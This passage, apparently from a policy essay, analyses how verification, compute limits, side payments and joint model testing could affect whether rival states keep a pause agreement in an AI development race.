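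The danger of discovering cheating late depends on what the follower could do with its lead. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the start could overtake a leader that kept its promise for three years, but the leader would still be the first to build AI better than human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead would be dangerous only if the follower could use it before the leader built that AI.

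Gan's result is also a reason not to compensate the follower with chips. A follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The governments could instead limit new computing power during the pause, which should give inspectors more time.

### Which remedy fits which motive

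Verification and reassurance help most when a government fears what its rival could do with a lead. They do not change the decision of a state that highly values the lead for its own sake. In the two-state game, racing against a rival that has verifiably stopped is worth about 4.9 to a state with a *k* of 0.5, so that state races even if inspection is perfect. Such a state would also care how an agreement divided harmless benefits, such as new medicines, so the agreement might have to balance those too.

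The rival could pay the state to stop racing. A payment of about 2.4 would be enough if it came at the rival's expense, because it would also improve the state's relative position. The rival would have good reason to pay, since it would lose far more by being left behind. But such a payment would reward the state for threatening to race, and might encourage it to ask for more later.

The state with a *k* of 0.5 would also stop racing if it came to believe that racing alone carried more than about a 14% chance of catastrophe, instead of 10%. Joint testing might therefore influence a government that inspections could not, if American and Chinese experts found the same dangerous behaviour in both countries' models. But if the tests made the danger look smaller than the government had feared, they could make it more willing to race.
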